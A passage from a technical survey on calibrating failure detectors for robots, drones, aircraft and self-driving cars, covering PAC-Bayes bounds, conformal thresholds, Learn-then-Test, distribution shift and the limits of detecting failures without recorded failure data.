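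true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution from a starting point chosen without these N environments. The margin grows with KL because the further the distribution moves, the more likely the networks are to have memorised the data. Farid and colleagues train the starting point on separate environments so that the distribution needs to move less. With 10,000 environments and 95% confidence, the margin is at least two percentage points even if KL is zero.

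This first bound covers the share of all runs that the detector gets wrong, which can be low even when the detector is useless. Farid and colleagues give an example with partly random outcomes in which one run in eight fails. The detector with the fewest errors always predicts success, so it is wrong on only 12.5% of runs but misses every failure. They therefore derive another bound, on a weighted sum of the FNR and the FPR. Putting all the weight on missed failures bounds the FNR alone.

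They tested the method on a drone flying between obstacles and on a robot arm grasping mugs. The drone experiments used 10,000 simulated environments for the starting point and another 10,000 for the bound, and the mug experiments used 5,000 for each. The table shows the bounds on the overall error:

| Task | Runs that fail | Limit on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions in simulation | Wrong predictions in real trials |
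|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, medium policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The limits are close to the simulated error rates. The guarantee covers only environments from the simulated source, and the real trials are too few to test the limits. The detector caught all 11 failures in its real flights, but a detector that misses 24% of failures would still have a 5% chance of catching all 11.

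Farid and colleagues also examined the average-case guarantee of Luo and colleagues. They repeated conformal calibration on their simple example with many training sets and a target FNR of 5%. The average FNR met the target, but many individual detectors exceeded it. The binomial calculation from the previous section gives the probability that a detector's true FNR exceeds 5% when its threshold is the most extreme recorded failure. This probability is 38% for 19 independent failures and 21% for 30.

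PAC-Bayes avoids this problem but needs many failures. When failures are rare, one part of the margin on the FNR is about (5/3)√(ln(2/δ) / number of failures). With 100 failures and 95% confidence, this part alone adds 32 percentage points. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate might need very many training runs.

They also state that high-confidence versions of conformal prediction are too hard to compute except in very simple settings. Thresholding a single score is simple enough, because the order-statistic rule needs only a sorted list. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) credits Vovk with guarantees of this kind as early as 2012. A team with as much data as Farid and colleagues had could train its detector on half of the environments and set the threshold using the failures in the other half. PAC-Bayes is a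 better fit for a team that wants to bound the error of the whole training procedure and cannot spare failures for a separate calibration set.

### Failures from a simulator

Even 20 failures may be too many to collect with real equipment. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses simulated and small-scale vehicles in its experiments partly because real-world data rarely contains many safety violations. A simulator can produce as many failures as a team needs, but the guarantee then applies to the real system only if the simulated failures are exchangeable with real ones.

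Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, use simulation to warn test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. Each simulation draws the aircraft's unknown properties at random and runs a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other. A flight is unsafe if its sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity. The researchers repeat the simulation until they have 50 unsafe flights.

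The monitor uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then compares that state's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one. The threshold comes from the 50 unsafe flights, so the lowest FNR the monitor can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. An alarm counts only if it comes at least a quarter of a second before the limit, which gives the pilot time to abort.

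The method scores each unsafe flight against all the others, as if it were new, so each one can serve as both a comparison example and a calibration case. The idea comes from *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), which used it to calibrate a monitor on all 25 of its unsafe examples and could therefore guarantee an FNR as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. The paper's baselines set aside ten unsafe examples for calibration, so the lowest FNR they could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%.

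Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten different sets of simulated flights and tested it on 500 trajectories. The average FNR stayed below the target. But the test flights also came from the simulator, so the experiment did not check the main assumption that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the simulated range. The 2% limit does not apply if the real aircraft responds in a way the simulated equations leave out.

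*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that learns whether a walking robot can make an emergency stop without falling. The paper identifies two ways simulated failures can differ from real ones. A simulated stop may begin from a posture the real robot never adopts, and the simulated robot may then move differently from the real one. The researchers start the simulated stops from postures recorded on the real robot and randomly vary the simulated physics. They suggest adjusting the threshold to compensate for any remaining mismatch. These steps probably make the simulation more realistic, but they don't establish exchangeability.

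A team can also train the detector in simulation and save its real recordings for setting the threshold. Errors in the simulator then affect the quality of the detector's scores, but the validity of the threshold depends only on the real recordings. *SAFECAST* (2026) took this approach with a robot policy and tested the result on real runs. Its detector had an F1 score (which combines the TPR with the PPV) of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a detector that used real data for both steps. Neither result is strong, but the comparison suggests that simulated training data need not make a detector worse.

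### When calibration and deployment differ

Sinha and colleagues include the difference between calibration and deployment in the bound itself. They adapted the method of Luo and colleagues, which judges one situation at a time, to an aircraft that checks its camera-based position estimate throughout a run. From each calibration run with a faulty estimate, they keep the detector's score at the moment of the first fault. If the score at that moment is high enough to raise an alarm, the alarm comes in time, whatever happened at the earlier steps. Each run therefore supplies one number, and the ranking argument applies despite the dependence between steps. Their bound is

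FNR ≤ ε + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV(P, P′)

P is the distribution of first faults in the calibration runs, including the aircraft's true state, its estimated state and the detector's score. P′ is the distribution of the same quantities in deployment, for runs with no earlier alarm. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ assign to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. TV appears in the bound because a missed fault is one such event, so its probability differs by at most TV between P and P′.

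Suppose 10% of faults occur in rain during calibration and 30% in deployment. Faults in rain look nothing like other faults, and the distribution of faults within each type stays the same. The total variation distance is then 20 percentage points, so a 5% bound on the FNR becomes 25%. The true rate would rise less. Even if all the missed faults occurred in rain, the detector would miss half of the rain faults, and its FNR would go from 5% to 15%. The correction can be very cautious because it has to allow for the worst possible event.

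Sinha and colleagues show how to make the term zero. The mixture of environments must stay the same, and the calibration runs must use the same controller as the deployed system. During calibration, a supervisor that knows the aircraft's true position triggers the fallback at the first real fault. This also makes failures easier to collect, because a fault is a position estimate outside the tolerance and the aircraft can brake before it leaves the runway.

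They calibrated the detector on 100 simulated runs in varied weather and tested it on 900 more. The measured FNR stayed within the bound at every setting. Calibrating for new weather took far less data than training the vision network, which had needed 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. The experiment supports the ranking bound, but it doesn't test the correction, because the calibration and test runs used the same mixture of weather and the total variation term was therefore zero by design.

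Outside such an experiment, the size of the term is rarely known. Sinha and colleagues note that no tight limit on it is possible without further assumptions. Estimating it requires recorded failures from deployment, usually a great many. Two small sets of continuous measurements have no values in common, so a direct comparison gives a distance of 1 even when both sets come from the same source. Grouping similar failures avoids this but requires enough failures in each group, and it can hide differences within a group. A team could instead measure how often the detector misses failures in deployment. That also requires recorded deployment failures, and a team that has them can use them to set a new threshold without knowing the distance.

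## Bounding both error rates at once

A threshold calculated from recorded successes limits false alarms, and one calculated from recorded failures limits missed failures. A team that wants both limits can calculate both thresholds, but its detector can use only one. Suppose the cup-placing arm needs a threshold of at least 20 to guarantee the false-alarm limit and at most 14 to guarantee the missed-failure limit. A threshold of 20 then guarantees only the false-alarm limit, 14 guarantees only the missed-failure limit, and 17 guarantees neither.

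If the two numbers come out in the opposite order, every threshold between 14 and 20 meets both requirements. Average-case guarantees still do not combine safely. Each guarantee is an average over all calibration sets, including those that would have prevented deployment, but the team deploys the detector only when the two numbers come out in the right order. The average error rate among deployed detectors can therefore exceed the limit. High-confidence guarantees are easier to combine, because the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing.

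Agia runs STAC alongside a second detector, a vision-language model. Only STAC has a guarantee, which covers false alarms. Agia makes no claim about the pair's error rates.

Two thresholds can also interfere with each other when they trigger different actions. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to decide when a language model should stop reasoning about a problem. The model stops at the upper threshold when it is confident of its answer, and at the lower threshold when the problem looks unsolvable. Stopping some problems at one threshold changes the mix of problems that can reach the other. Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold first and then the lower one, and they acknowledge that this loses some rigour. The rate of wrong answers at the upper threshold can exceed its limit if the lower threshold cuts off more solvable problems than unsolvable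 ones.

### When the scores overlap

More data cannot resolve the conflict if successes and failures have similar scores. Suppose the highest scores of successful runs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of failed runs have the same distribution shifted up by 1.5. An FPR of 10% requires a threshold of 1.28, and only 59% of failures exceed it. A TPR of 80% at the same FPR would require the two means to be at least 2.12 standard deviations apart.

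On the ROC graph, the two targets mark out a rectangle in the top left corner, and a threshold can meet both only if the curve enters it. A better score can raise the curve, but for any detector, TPR − FPR is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of its observations in successful and failed runs. Targets of 80% TPR and 10% FPR therefore require a distance of at least 0.7.

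Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, get round this limit by allowing a third answer. Their classifier has two thresholds and leaves every case between them undecided. It then controls both error rates among the cases it decides. For a failure detector, the second of these rates would be

selective FNR = P(no alarm | failure, decided)

The guarantee covers both selective rates at once with high confidence, however good or bad the score is. It also holds if failures become more or less common, as long as the failures and successes themselves don't change. In tests on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the limit was 25% on each error, and the data was split randomly 1,000 times. A conventional classifier that had to decide every case usually met the limit on the error it controlled, but its other error rate was far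 above 25%. When the method could leave cases undecided, the typical value of each selective rate was below the limit.

A detector can have a low selective error rate and still leave many failures undecided. If it leaves 60 of 100 failures undecided, raises an alarm in 32 and misses 8, its selective FNR is 20%, although only 32% of the failures set off an alarm. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) shows in general that, with one error rate fixed, leaving more cases undecided lowers the other, down to a limit that depends on the two distributions. A robot also needs a fallback for undecided runs, such as slowing down until an operator has looked, because stopping the arm every time would bring back the false alarms and carrying on would bring back the missed failures.

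### Learn-then-Test

For a detector with one threshold, the general method is *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which can control any set of error rates. Given an FPR limit α, a TPR target β and a permitted chance of error δ, it treats each possible threshold as a claim to be tested.

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, count the false alarms a among the n recorded successes and the misses b among the m recorded failures.
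3. Calculate two p-values, P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ a) and P(Binomial(m, 1 − β) ≤ b).
4. Keep the larger of the two.
5. Accept the candidate if this p-value is no greater than δ, after a correction for the number of candidates.
6. Use any accepted threshold. If there is none, return no threshold.

The first p-value is the chance of seeing at most the observed number of false alarms if the true FPR were exactly α, so a small value is evidence that the true FPR is below α. The second p-value is defined the same way for missed failures.

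Using the larger p-value avoids having to divide δ between the two limits. An unacceptable threshold breaks at least one limit, and the p-value for that limit is δ or less with probability at most δ. The larger p-value is δ or less only when both p-values are, so the threshold passes with probability at most δ.

Suppose a team wants an FPR of at most 10% and a TPR of at least 80%, with δ = 0.1. It has chosen one threshold in advance, for example with the data it used to tune the detector. On new recordings, the detector raises an alarm in 4 of 100 successes and misses 3 of 40 failures. The p-values are 0.024 and 0.028, both below 0.1, so the threshold passes.

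If there are only 20 failures and the detector misses 2 of them, the second p-value is 0.21 and the threshold fails. The measured TPR is 90%, well above the target, but a detector with a true TPR of 80% would do at least as well in about one experiment out of five.

When no candidate passes, the method abstains, meaning it returns no threshold. (An undecided case, by contrast, concerns a single run of a detector already in use.) Abstaining counts as keeping the guarantee, since no threshold has broken a limit. Reports of results should account for this. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which calibrates image classifiers in a similar way, returns "not certified" in such cases and records the error rate as undefined, not zero.

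Abstention does not prove that the detector is inadequate. Suppose a detector has a true FPR of 5% and a true TPR of 90%, well inside both limits in the example. With 100 successes, 40 failures and a single pre-chosen threshold, it passes if it raises at most 5 false alarms and misses at most 4 failures. The probability of both is only 39%. In the other 61% of cases, the team would need more recordings to show that the same detector meets the limits.

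Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method for controlling two error rates at once on an image classifier. The classifier had to reject at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar, and for the rest it had to return a set of labels that included the right one 99% of the time. They used 8,000 images for calibration, allowed a 10% chance of breaking the limits (δ = 0.1), and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. One version of the method broke the limits in 10% of the repetitions.

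### The cost of searching for a threshold

Trying more thresholds raises the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of candidate thresholds. In the example above, the larger p-value of 0.028 would still pass with three candidates, where the level is 0.033, but not with four.

Fixed-sequence testing, which is less wasteful, tests the candidates in a preset order and stops at the first that fails. A bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, so every test can use the full δ. With two opposing limits, however, a single sequence from either end usually stops immediately, because the lowest thresholds cause too many false alarms and the highest miss too many failures. The acceptable thresholds are in the middle, so Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide δ by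 the number of starts.

A failure detector has a simpler option, because raising its threshold can only lower the FPR and raise the FNR. A team can test the false-alarm limit alone from the highest threshold downwards, then the missed-failure limit alone from the lowest threshold upwards. Each sequence of tests uses half of δ, however many candidate thresholds there are. Any threshold that passes both sequences is acceptable. This amounts to applying the order-statistic rule once to successes and once to failures, and abstaining if the lowest threshold that passes the false-alarm test is above the highest that passes the missed-failure test.

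For an FPR of at most 10%, a TPR of at least 80% and δ = 0.1, the approaches allow the following numbers of errors:

| Approach | Level for each test | False alarms allowed in 100 successes | Misses allowed in 40 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold chosen in advance | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| Two sequences, one for each limit | 0.05 | 4 | 3 |
| 40 starting points | 0.0025 | 2 | 1 |
| Bonferroni with 181 candidates | 0.00055 | 1 | 0 |

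The 4 false alarms and 3 misses from the example are therefore enough even if the team searches every possible threshold, provided it uses the direction in which each rate moves as the threshold rises.

Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MultiRisk*, make the same criticism of Learn-then-Test for the related problem of filtering language model output with several scores. They argue that its general correction becomes too cautious when the error rates rise and fall predictably. Their own method sets the thresholds one after the other and limits every error rate, but only on average. Rava and Gang search over pairs of thresholds. They avoid correcting for the number of pairs by tracking all the tests with one random process, whose chance of crossing a limit they can calculate exactly. In their applications, their method decided substantially more cases than Learn-then-Test.

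### A joint guarantee for robot policies

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Learn-then-Test to robots in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small neural network that computes a failure score at each step from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn the warning signs rather than the aftermath.

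The second target is an early TPR, the share of failures in which the first alarm comes no later than the moment of failure. That moment is when the decisive mistake becomes apparent, or when an operator would take over. A Gemini model labelled this moment from the video of each run, so the guarantee depends on those labels.

The calibration experiment used 2,180 simulated runs on 218 tasks, of which 1,258 runs failed. Podolinsky and colleagues split the data in 14 ways, each time keeping some tasks out of both training and calibration. Three splits held out individual tasks, three held out new combinations of familiar elements, and eight held out a whole skill, such as pushing a button. They divided the runs on the remaining, "seen" tasks at random, so that the guarantee applied to new runs on those tasks. Each calibration set contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures.

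They tried 181 thresholds with 40 starting points and δ = 0.1, and used the accepted threshold with the highest early TPR. On seen tasks, both targets were met in every split that Learn-then-Test certified. The table shows how many splits these were, and what happened on unseen tasks:

| FPR limit | Early-TPR target | Splits certified | Average FPR, seen tasks | Average FPR, unseen tasks | FPR limit met, unseen tasks | Early-TPR target met, unseen tasks |
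|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 9.8% | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 12.4% | 22.7% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 24.5% | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 24.1% | 43.3% | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 59.2% | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

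For FPR limits of 15% and above, the method abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 splits. These counts are a poor guide to how often a user would face abstention, because Podolinsky and colleagues did not fix the early-TPR targets in advance. For each FPR limit, they report the highest target that the method could certify in at least half of the splits. None of the reported targets reaches 80%, even when false alarms are allowed in half of all successful runs.

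The weakest pair of targets, 15% and 15%, guarantees nothing beyond chance, because a detector that raised an alarm in a random 15% of runs would meet both. At those settings, VLA-TuG did much better than chance, with an average early TPR of 39% on seen tasks, but the guarantee does not cover this improvement.

Podolinsky and colleagues interpret abstention as a sign that the model cannot support the requested rates, but the small calibration sets and strict correction are at least part of the reason. With 40 starting points, a 10% FPR limit allows no false alarms among 66 successes and only one among 90. Testing the two limits in separate sequences would have allowed two and four, respectively. The real-robot experiments had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration. With the same correction, even 14 successes with no false alarms could not certify an FPR limit below 35%. Podolinsky and colleagues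 left the real robot out of the analysis.

Putting α and β into the earlier formula for the PPV gives a lower limit on the probability that an alarm is real, where p is again the share of runs that fail:

PPV ≥ pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

A guarantee on the FPR alone cannot provide this, because the detector might catch no failures. For the targets in the table, the limit is between 58% and 71%. The lowest value, for the 15% and 15% targets, is the share of runs that failed in the calibration data. On seen tasks the measured PPV was higher, from 92.5% at the strictest certified targets to 80.2% at the loosest.

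These values depend on a policy that fails in more than half of its runs. If it failed in 5% of runs, targets of 20% and 35% would guarantee a PPV of only 8%. The share of failures can also change with the task. On unseen tasks, the limit held in 70% to 100% of certified splits, depending on the targets. Podolinsky and colleagues attribute most of the violations to a change in the share of failures. In their results, though, using the true share instead of the estimate only reduces violations from five to four.

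### The comparison with conformal thresholds

Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated VLA-TuG with two conformal methods, a constant threshold and a band. On seen tasks, the constant threshold met the FPR limit in 57% to 71% of the 14 splits, depending on the limit, and the band met it in 50% to 79%. They contrast these figures with 100% for Learn-then-Test and warn that existing methods can give a false sense of safety.

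The conformal results are close to what an average-case guarantee predicts. The true FPR varies around its average from one calibration set to the next, as the Beta calculation showed, and the small test set adds variation to the measured FPR. With 78 successes for calibration and 78 for testing, a valid conformal threshold should keep the measured FPR within the limit in 56% to 61% of splits. For limits of 10%, 20% and 50%, the constant threshold had average FPRs of 9.3%, 19.2% and 46.1%, each below its limit.

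The 100% also covers only the splits in which Learn-then-Test did not abstain, whereas the conformal figures include all 14. For four of the six pairs of targets, that leaves only seven or eight splits. A guarantee that held just 65% of the time would still hold in seven out of seven splits about once in 20 experiments.

The difference is larger on unseen tasks, where none of the methods has a valid guarantee. For limits from 15% to 50%, the certified thresholds met the FPR limit in 40% to 86% of splits, compared with at most 21% for the constant conformal threshold and at most 29% for the band. The certified thresholds met the early-TPR target in 57% to 90% of certified splits. Because Podolinsky and colleagues report the two rates separately, we know only that both targets were met together in at most 40% to 75% of certified splits, depending on the limit. They caution that the percentages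 indicate only trends, since the 14 splits contain just ten different sets of unseen tasks.

Most of this advantage probably comes from the wider safety margin. With a 20% limit, Learn-then-Test chose thresholds with an average FPR of 10.4% on seen tasks and 15.5% on unseen ones. The constant conformal threshold with a 10% limit had almost the same averages, 9.3% and 15.6%. The early TPRs on unseen tasks were also close, at 37.0% and 35.3%. These averages cover different splits, seven for Learn-then-Test and all 14 for the conformal threshold, but they suggest that the two methods chose similar thresholds. The average FPR rose by a similar amount on unseen tasks for both methods, which left Learn-then-Test within its 20% limit and the conformal threshold above its 10% limit.

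## What cannot be guaranteed without data or assumptions

Every guarantee so far has come from recorded runs, which are expensive to collect. Without them, no score or rule, however good, can guarantee an error rate unless the team assumes something about the runs it has not seen.

### Failures that look like successes

Suppose the team has recorded no failures but wants the detector on its cup-placing arm to catch at least 95% of failures of any kind. Some cups may have hidden cracks and break a minute after the arm puts them down. The camera images and movements in those runs can have the same distribution as in successful runs, so to raise an alarm in 95% of these failures, the detector has to raise one in 95% of successful runs too.

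In general, let P be the distribution of everything the detector observes in successful runs, Q the distribution in failed runs, and ε the permitted FNR. The guarantee requires

Q(alarm) ≥ 1 − ε for every possible Q

Since Q = P is one of the possibilities,

FPR = P(alarm) ≥ 1 − ε

The TPR that the team can guarantee is therefore never higher than the FPR, which puts the detector on or below the diagonal of the ROC graph. Raising an alarm at random in 95% of runs does as well. Meeting limits on the FPR and FNR that add up to 100% therefore doesn't show that a detector is better than chance. The 15% FPR and 15% early-TPR targets in the previous section are such a pair, because a 15% TPR is an 85% FNR.

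Nothing in this argument depends on how much the team knows about successes, so even exact knowledge of P would not help.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that a score can fail to detect failures even when failed and successful runs have different distributions. Suppose a score has the same value for two camera views, one with the cup's handle on the left and one with it on the right, and both views are equally common in successful runs. If failed runs show the left-hand view twice as often and never show the right-hand one, their images differ from those of successful runs but their scores have the same distribution. The TPR then equals the FPR at every threshold. A different score could separate the two views, but there would be other failures it could not detect. As *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution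 Detection* (2025) restates the condition, such failures exist for any score whose values, over a range with positive probability, can each come from more than one observation.

Detectors built without failure data can still work well if the failures are of the expected kind. Agia uses STAC to detect erratic policy behavior and the vision-language model to detect when the task stops progressing. This division is an assumption about how policies fail. An arm that smoothly puts a cup on the wrong shelf can have consistent plans, and STAC would then score the run like a success.

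### What a few recordings change

Recorded failures relax the limit gradually. Luo and colleagues prove that a detector with T recorded failures and a guaranteed FNR of at most ε has

FPR ≥ 1 − (1 + T)ε

if it uses only the order of the scores. With T = 0, this is the limit derived above.

A detector that lets even one of the T + 1 ranks pass without an alarm misses at least 1/(T + 1) of failures, by the ranking argument. With nine recorded failures that is 10%, twice the permitted 5%. To get down to 5%, the detector has to raise an alarm at random in half of the cases it would otherwise let pass. These random alarms are just as frequent on successful runs, so the FPR is at least 50%, even if the score separates successes from failures perfectly.

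Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit also applies to rules that use more than the order of the scores, such as their size. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) adapts a theorem from classical statistics that suggests a way to prove this. According to the theorem, a test that keeps its error rate at or below a given level for every exchangeable distribution must also do so for every fixed collection of cases when only their order is random. The paper applies the theorem to prediction sets, but the same reasoning applies to failure detectors.

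A guarantee for every exchangeable source of failures has to cover a source that produces the same ten cases, nine recorded failures and one success, in random order. The success comes last, as the new case, one time in ten. If the detector then raises no alarm with probability s, its FNR for this source is at least s/10, so keeping FNR within 5% requires s to be at most 50%. This holds whatever formula the detector uses and however many successes the team has recorded.

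The limit is looser if the guarantee only has to cover independent failures, because ten shuffled cases are not independent draws. The argument then needs a source that draws each case independently, usually from the real failures and occasionally from the successes. With four recorded failures and one draw in five from the successes, the chance that only the new case is a success is 0.2 × 0.8^4, or 8.2%. To keep the FNR within 5%, the detector can let at most 61% of successes pass, so its FPR is at least 39%. With nine recorded failures, this version of the argument no longer gives a limit.

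Exchanging the roles of successes and failures gives the corresponding limit for false alarms. If a team has recorded no successes and wants an FPR of at most α for every possible distribution of successes, one of those distributions looks exactly like the failures. The detector can then raise an alarm in at most a share α of failures. With n recorded successes, the shuffling argument gives

TPR ≤ (n + 1)α

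For a 5% limit on either error rate, the best that any detector can do under exchangeability alone is:

| Recorded cases of the relevant kind | Lowest FPR, with FNR guaranteed from failures | Highest TPR, with FPR guaranteed from successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 14 | 25% | 75% |
| 19 or more | no restriction | no restriction |

Recordings of successes and recordings of failures cannot replace each other, so adding a thousand successes doesn't change the middle column. The restrictions disappear at 19 cases, which is also the smallest number at which conformal calibration gives a useful threshold. Below 19, the table allows more than the conformal rule, which doesn't use random alarms.

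Another method that assumes only exchangeability would not avoid these limits. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that any such method is equivalent to conformal prediction with some choice of score, provided the method's output does not depend on the order of the calibration data.

### Learning from normal inputs alone

Detecting failures of an unknown kind poses the same problem as detecting unfamiliar inputs, and research on out-of-distribution detection has examined when a detector can learn to recognise inputs absent from its training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the task learnable if some training procedure, given only normal inputs, approaches the best achievable detector as the training data grows. The procedure must do so at a common rate for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions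 under consideration.

If every pair is allowed, they prove that the task is not learnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice. This is because the best decision where normal and abnormal inputs look alike depends on how common each is, which cannot be learned from normal training data. They prove a similar result for the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so normal data alone is not enough even to determine which of two inputs should have the higher score.

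Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap between normal and abnormal inputs, the task remains unlearnable for families of detectors with limited flexibility, which generally include neural networks of a fixed size, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the result to detectors of unlimited flexibility. Abnormal inputs could lie in the gaps between any finite set of normal inputs. If a share p of inputs is abnormal, no training procedure can keep its expected share of wrong decisions below p(1 − p) in every case. With p = 10%, that limit is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm.

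Garov and Chaudhuri then look for additional assumptions that make the task learnable, in either a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the procedure keeps drawing normal examples until it has enough, with no way to know beforehand how many it will need. In the stronger sense, a single number of examples is enough for every distribution that satisfies the assumption.

| Assumption about normal and abnormal inputs | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
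|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Only if normal inputs lie in a region of known size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one kind has a known degree of smoothness | Yes | Only if normal inputs lie in a region of known size |
| They do not overlap, and normal inputs fill a region without dents or holes | Not with two or more measurements | Not with two or more measurements |
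| The same, and normal inputs have a density | Yes | Not with two or more measurements |

The simplest detector relies on a known gap between normal and abnormal inputs. It raises an alarm unless the new input is within the gap's width of some recorded normal input. An abnormal input can never be that close, so the FNR is zero even with no recorded failures. The FPR is the share of normal inputs that are not that close to any recorded one, and it falls as more normal inputs are recorded. But a low FPR can require an enormous number of recordings. If each of ten measurements has ten clearly different levels, there are ten billion combinations, and normal inputs could occur in any of them.

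The assumption of a density matters in the last row because, without it, nearly all normal inputs could lie exactly on a boundary such as a circle. Finitely many points on a circle span a polygon, and almost all other points on the circle lie outside that polygon.

Fang and colleagues also consider the case where only finitely many normal distributions are possible. If inputs are bounded, the task is learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single detector is nearly as good as possible both on normal inputs and on every abnormal distribution that could accompany them. Normal data can help find that detector, but we have to assume that it exists.

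These assumptions are hard to satisfy for a robot. Policies also fail in familiar situations, and a run that ends in failure may begin with the same images as a successful one. Zhang and colleagues point out that when successes and failures share observations, even an exact model of the successes may give a worse score than an inaccurate one, because the best score is the ratio of an observation's probability in failures to its probability in successes. Calculating that ratio requires knowledge of the failures.

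A trained model can score inputs badly even when the assumption about those inputs is correct. Zhang and colleagues discuss models that estimate how probable an image is. When trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, these models assign higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on, so a detector that flags improbable images does worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the models' estimates are wrong than that house numbers really are probable under the training distribution, as some researchers had suggested. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from a source of animals and vehicles, however many samples they took.

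### Assumptions in place of recordings

An assumption can replace some or all of the recordings. Suppose the highest score in each successful run follows a normal distribution. If the team knows its mean and standard deviation, a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean has an FPR of exactly 5%, with no recordings at all. If the team knows only that the distribution is normal, it can record five independent successes and set the threshold 2.34 sample standard deviations above the mean of their highest scores. The FPR is then exactly 5% on average over sets of recordings. Without the assumption, the team needs 19 successes. But if very high scores are more common than a normal distribution implies, the true rate can be above 5%, and five runs are too few to detect this.

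The threshold for five runs is a one-sided version of the textbook prediction interval for linear regression. Tibshirani and colleagues use this interval to illustrate what assuming a model adds. If the model is correct, the interval's error rate holds at each value of the inputs, so for the arm the FPR would be 5% at every light level, not just overall. Tibshirani and colleagues also note that no method valid for all independent data can guarantee this without being so cautious that it is useless.

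A threshold set without data can limit an error rate only under an assumption about the successes, the failures or the gap between them. An assumption about the successes alone can limit false alarms, but a useful limit on missed failures requires an assumption about the failures or the gap.

One possible substitute for held-out data is the monitored model's own predictions. Luo and colleagues point out that if a trajectory predictor were always right, a system that warned whenever the predicted distance fell below the safety limit would never raise a false alarm or miss a failure. Real predictors are not guaranteed to be right, so a guarantee based on their predictions has to assume that their stated uncertainty is correct. Another possible substitute is a known noise law, a formula for how much the score varies when nothing is wrong. It can replace recorded successes, but it does not limit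 the rate of missed failures.

Other candidates use data the team already has or will collect anyway. Training data is plentiful, but its scores may be too low, as they may have been for FIPER. Unlabelled data from deployment reflects current conditions but does not show which runs failed. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that no rule can use such data to tell successes whose scores have drifted upwards from failures that resemble them. Later feedback provides real outcomes, but only after the detector has been in use for some time, and only for runs it did not stop.

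## Thresholds from the monitored model's own predictions

A trajectory predictor usually gives a whole distribution of possible futures. A neighbouring car might stay in its lane with high probability and turn with low probability. The distribution shows how much variation the model predicts, so a detector can raise an alarm when the actual outcome is extreme by that standard. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a detector for self-driving cars and calculated its threshold from a formula, with no recorded cases. (Farid was also first author of the PAC-Bayes paper on drones and mugs.)

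### The p-quantile detector

The detector compares observed and predicted costs rather than positions. A cost is a number that the self-driving car's planner gives to a situation, with higher numbers for worse situations. In the main experiment, the cost was a weighted sum of seven terms, including closeness to other road users, time to collision, speeding and discomfort. If another car unexpectedly turns into the self-driving car's path, the observed cost is higher than most of the predicted costs. If it turns away instead, the prediction is just as wrong, but the cost falls and the detector raises no alarm.

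For one neighbouring road user and one future time step, the detector takes four steps.

1. Draw M possible trajectories from the predictor.
2. Calculate the cost of each one.
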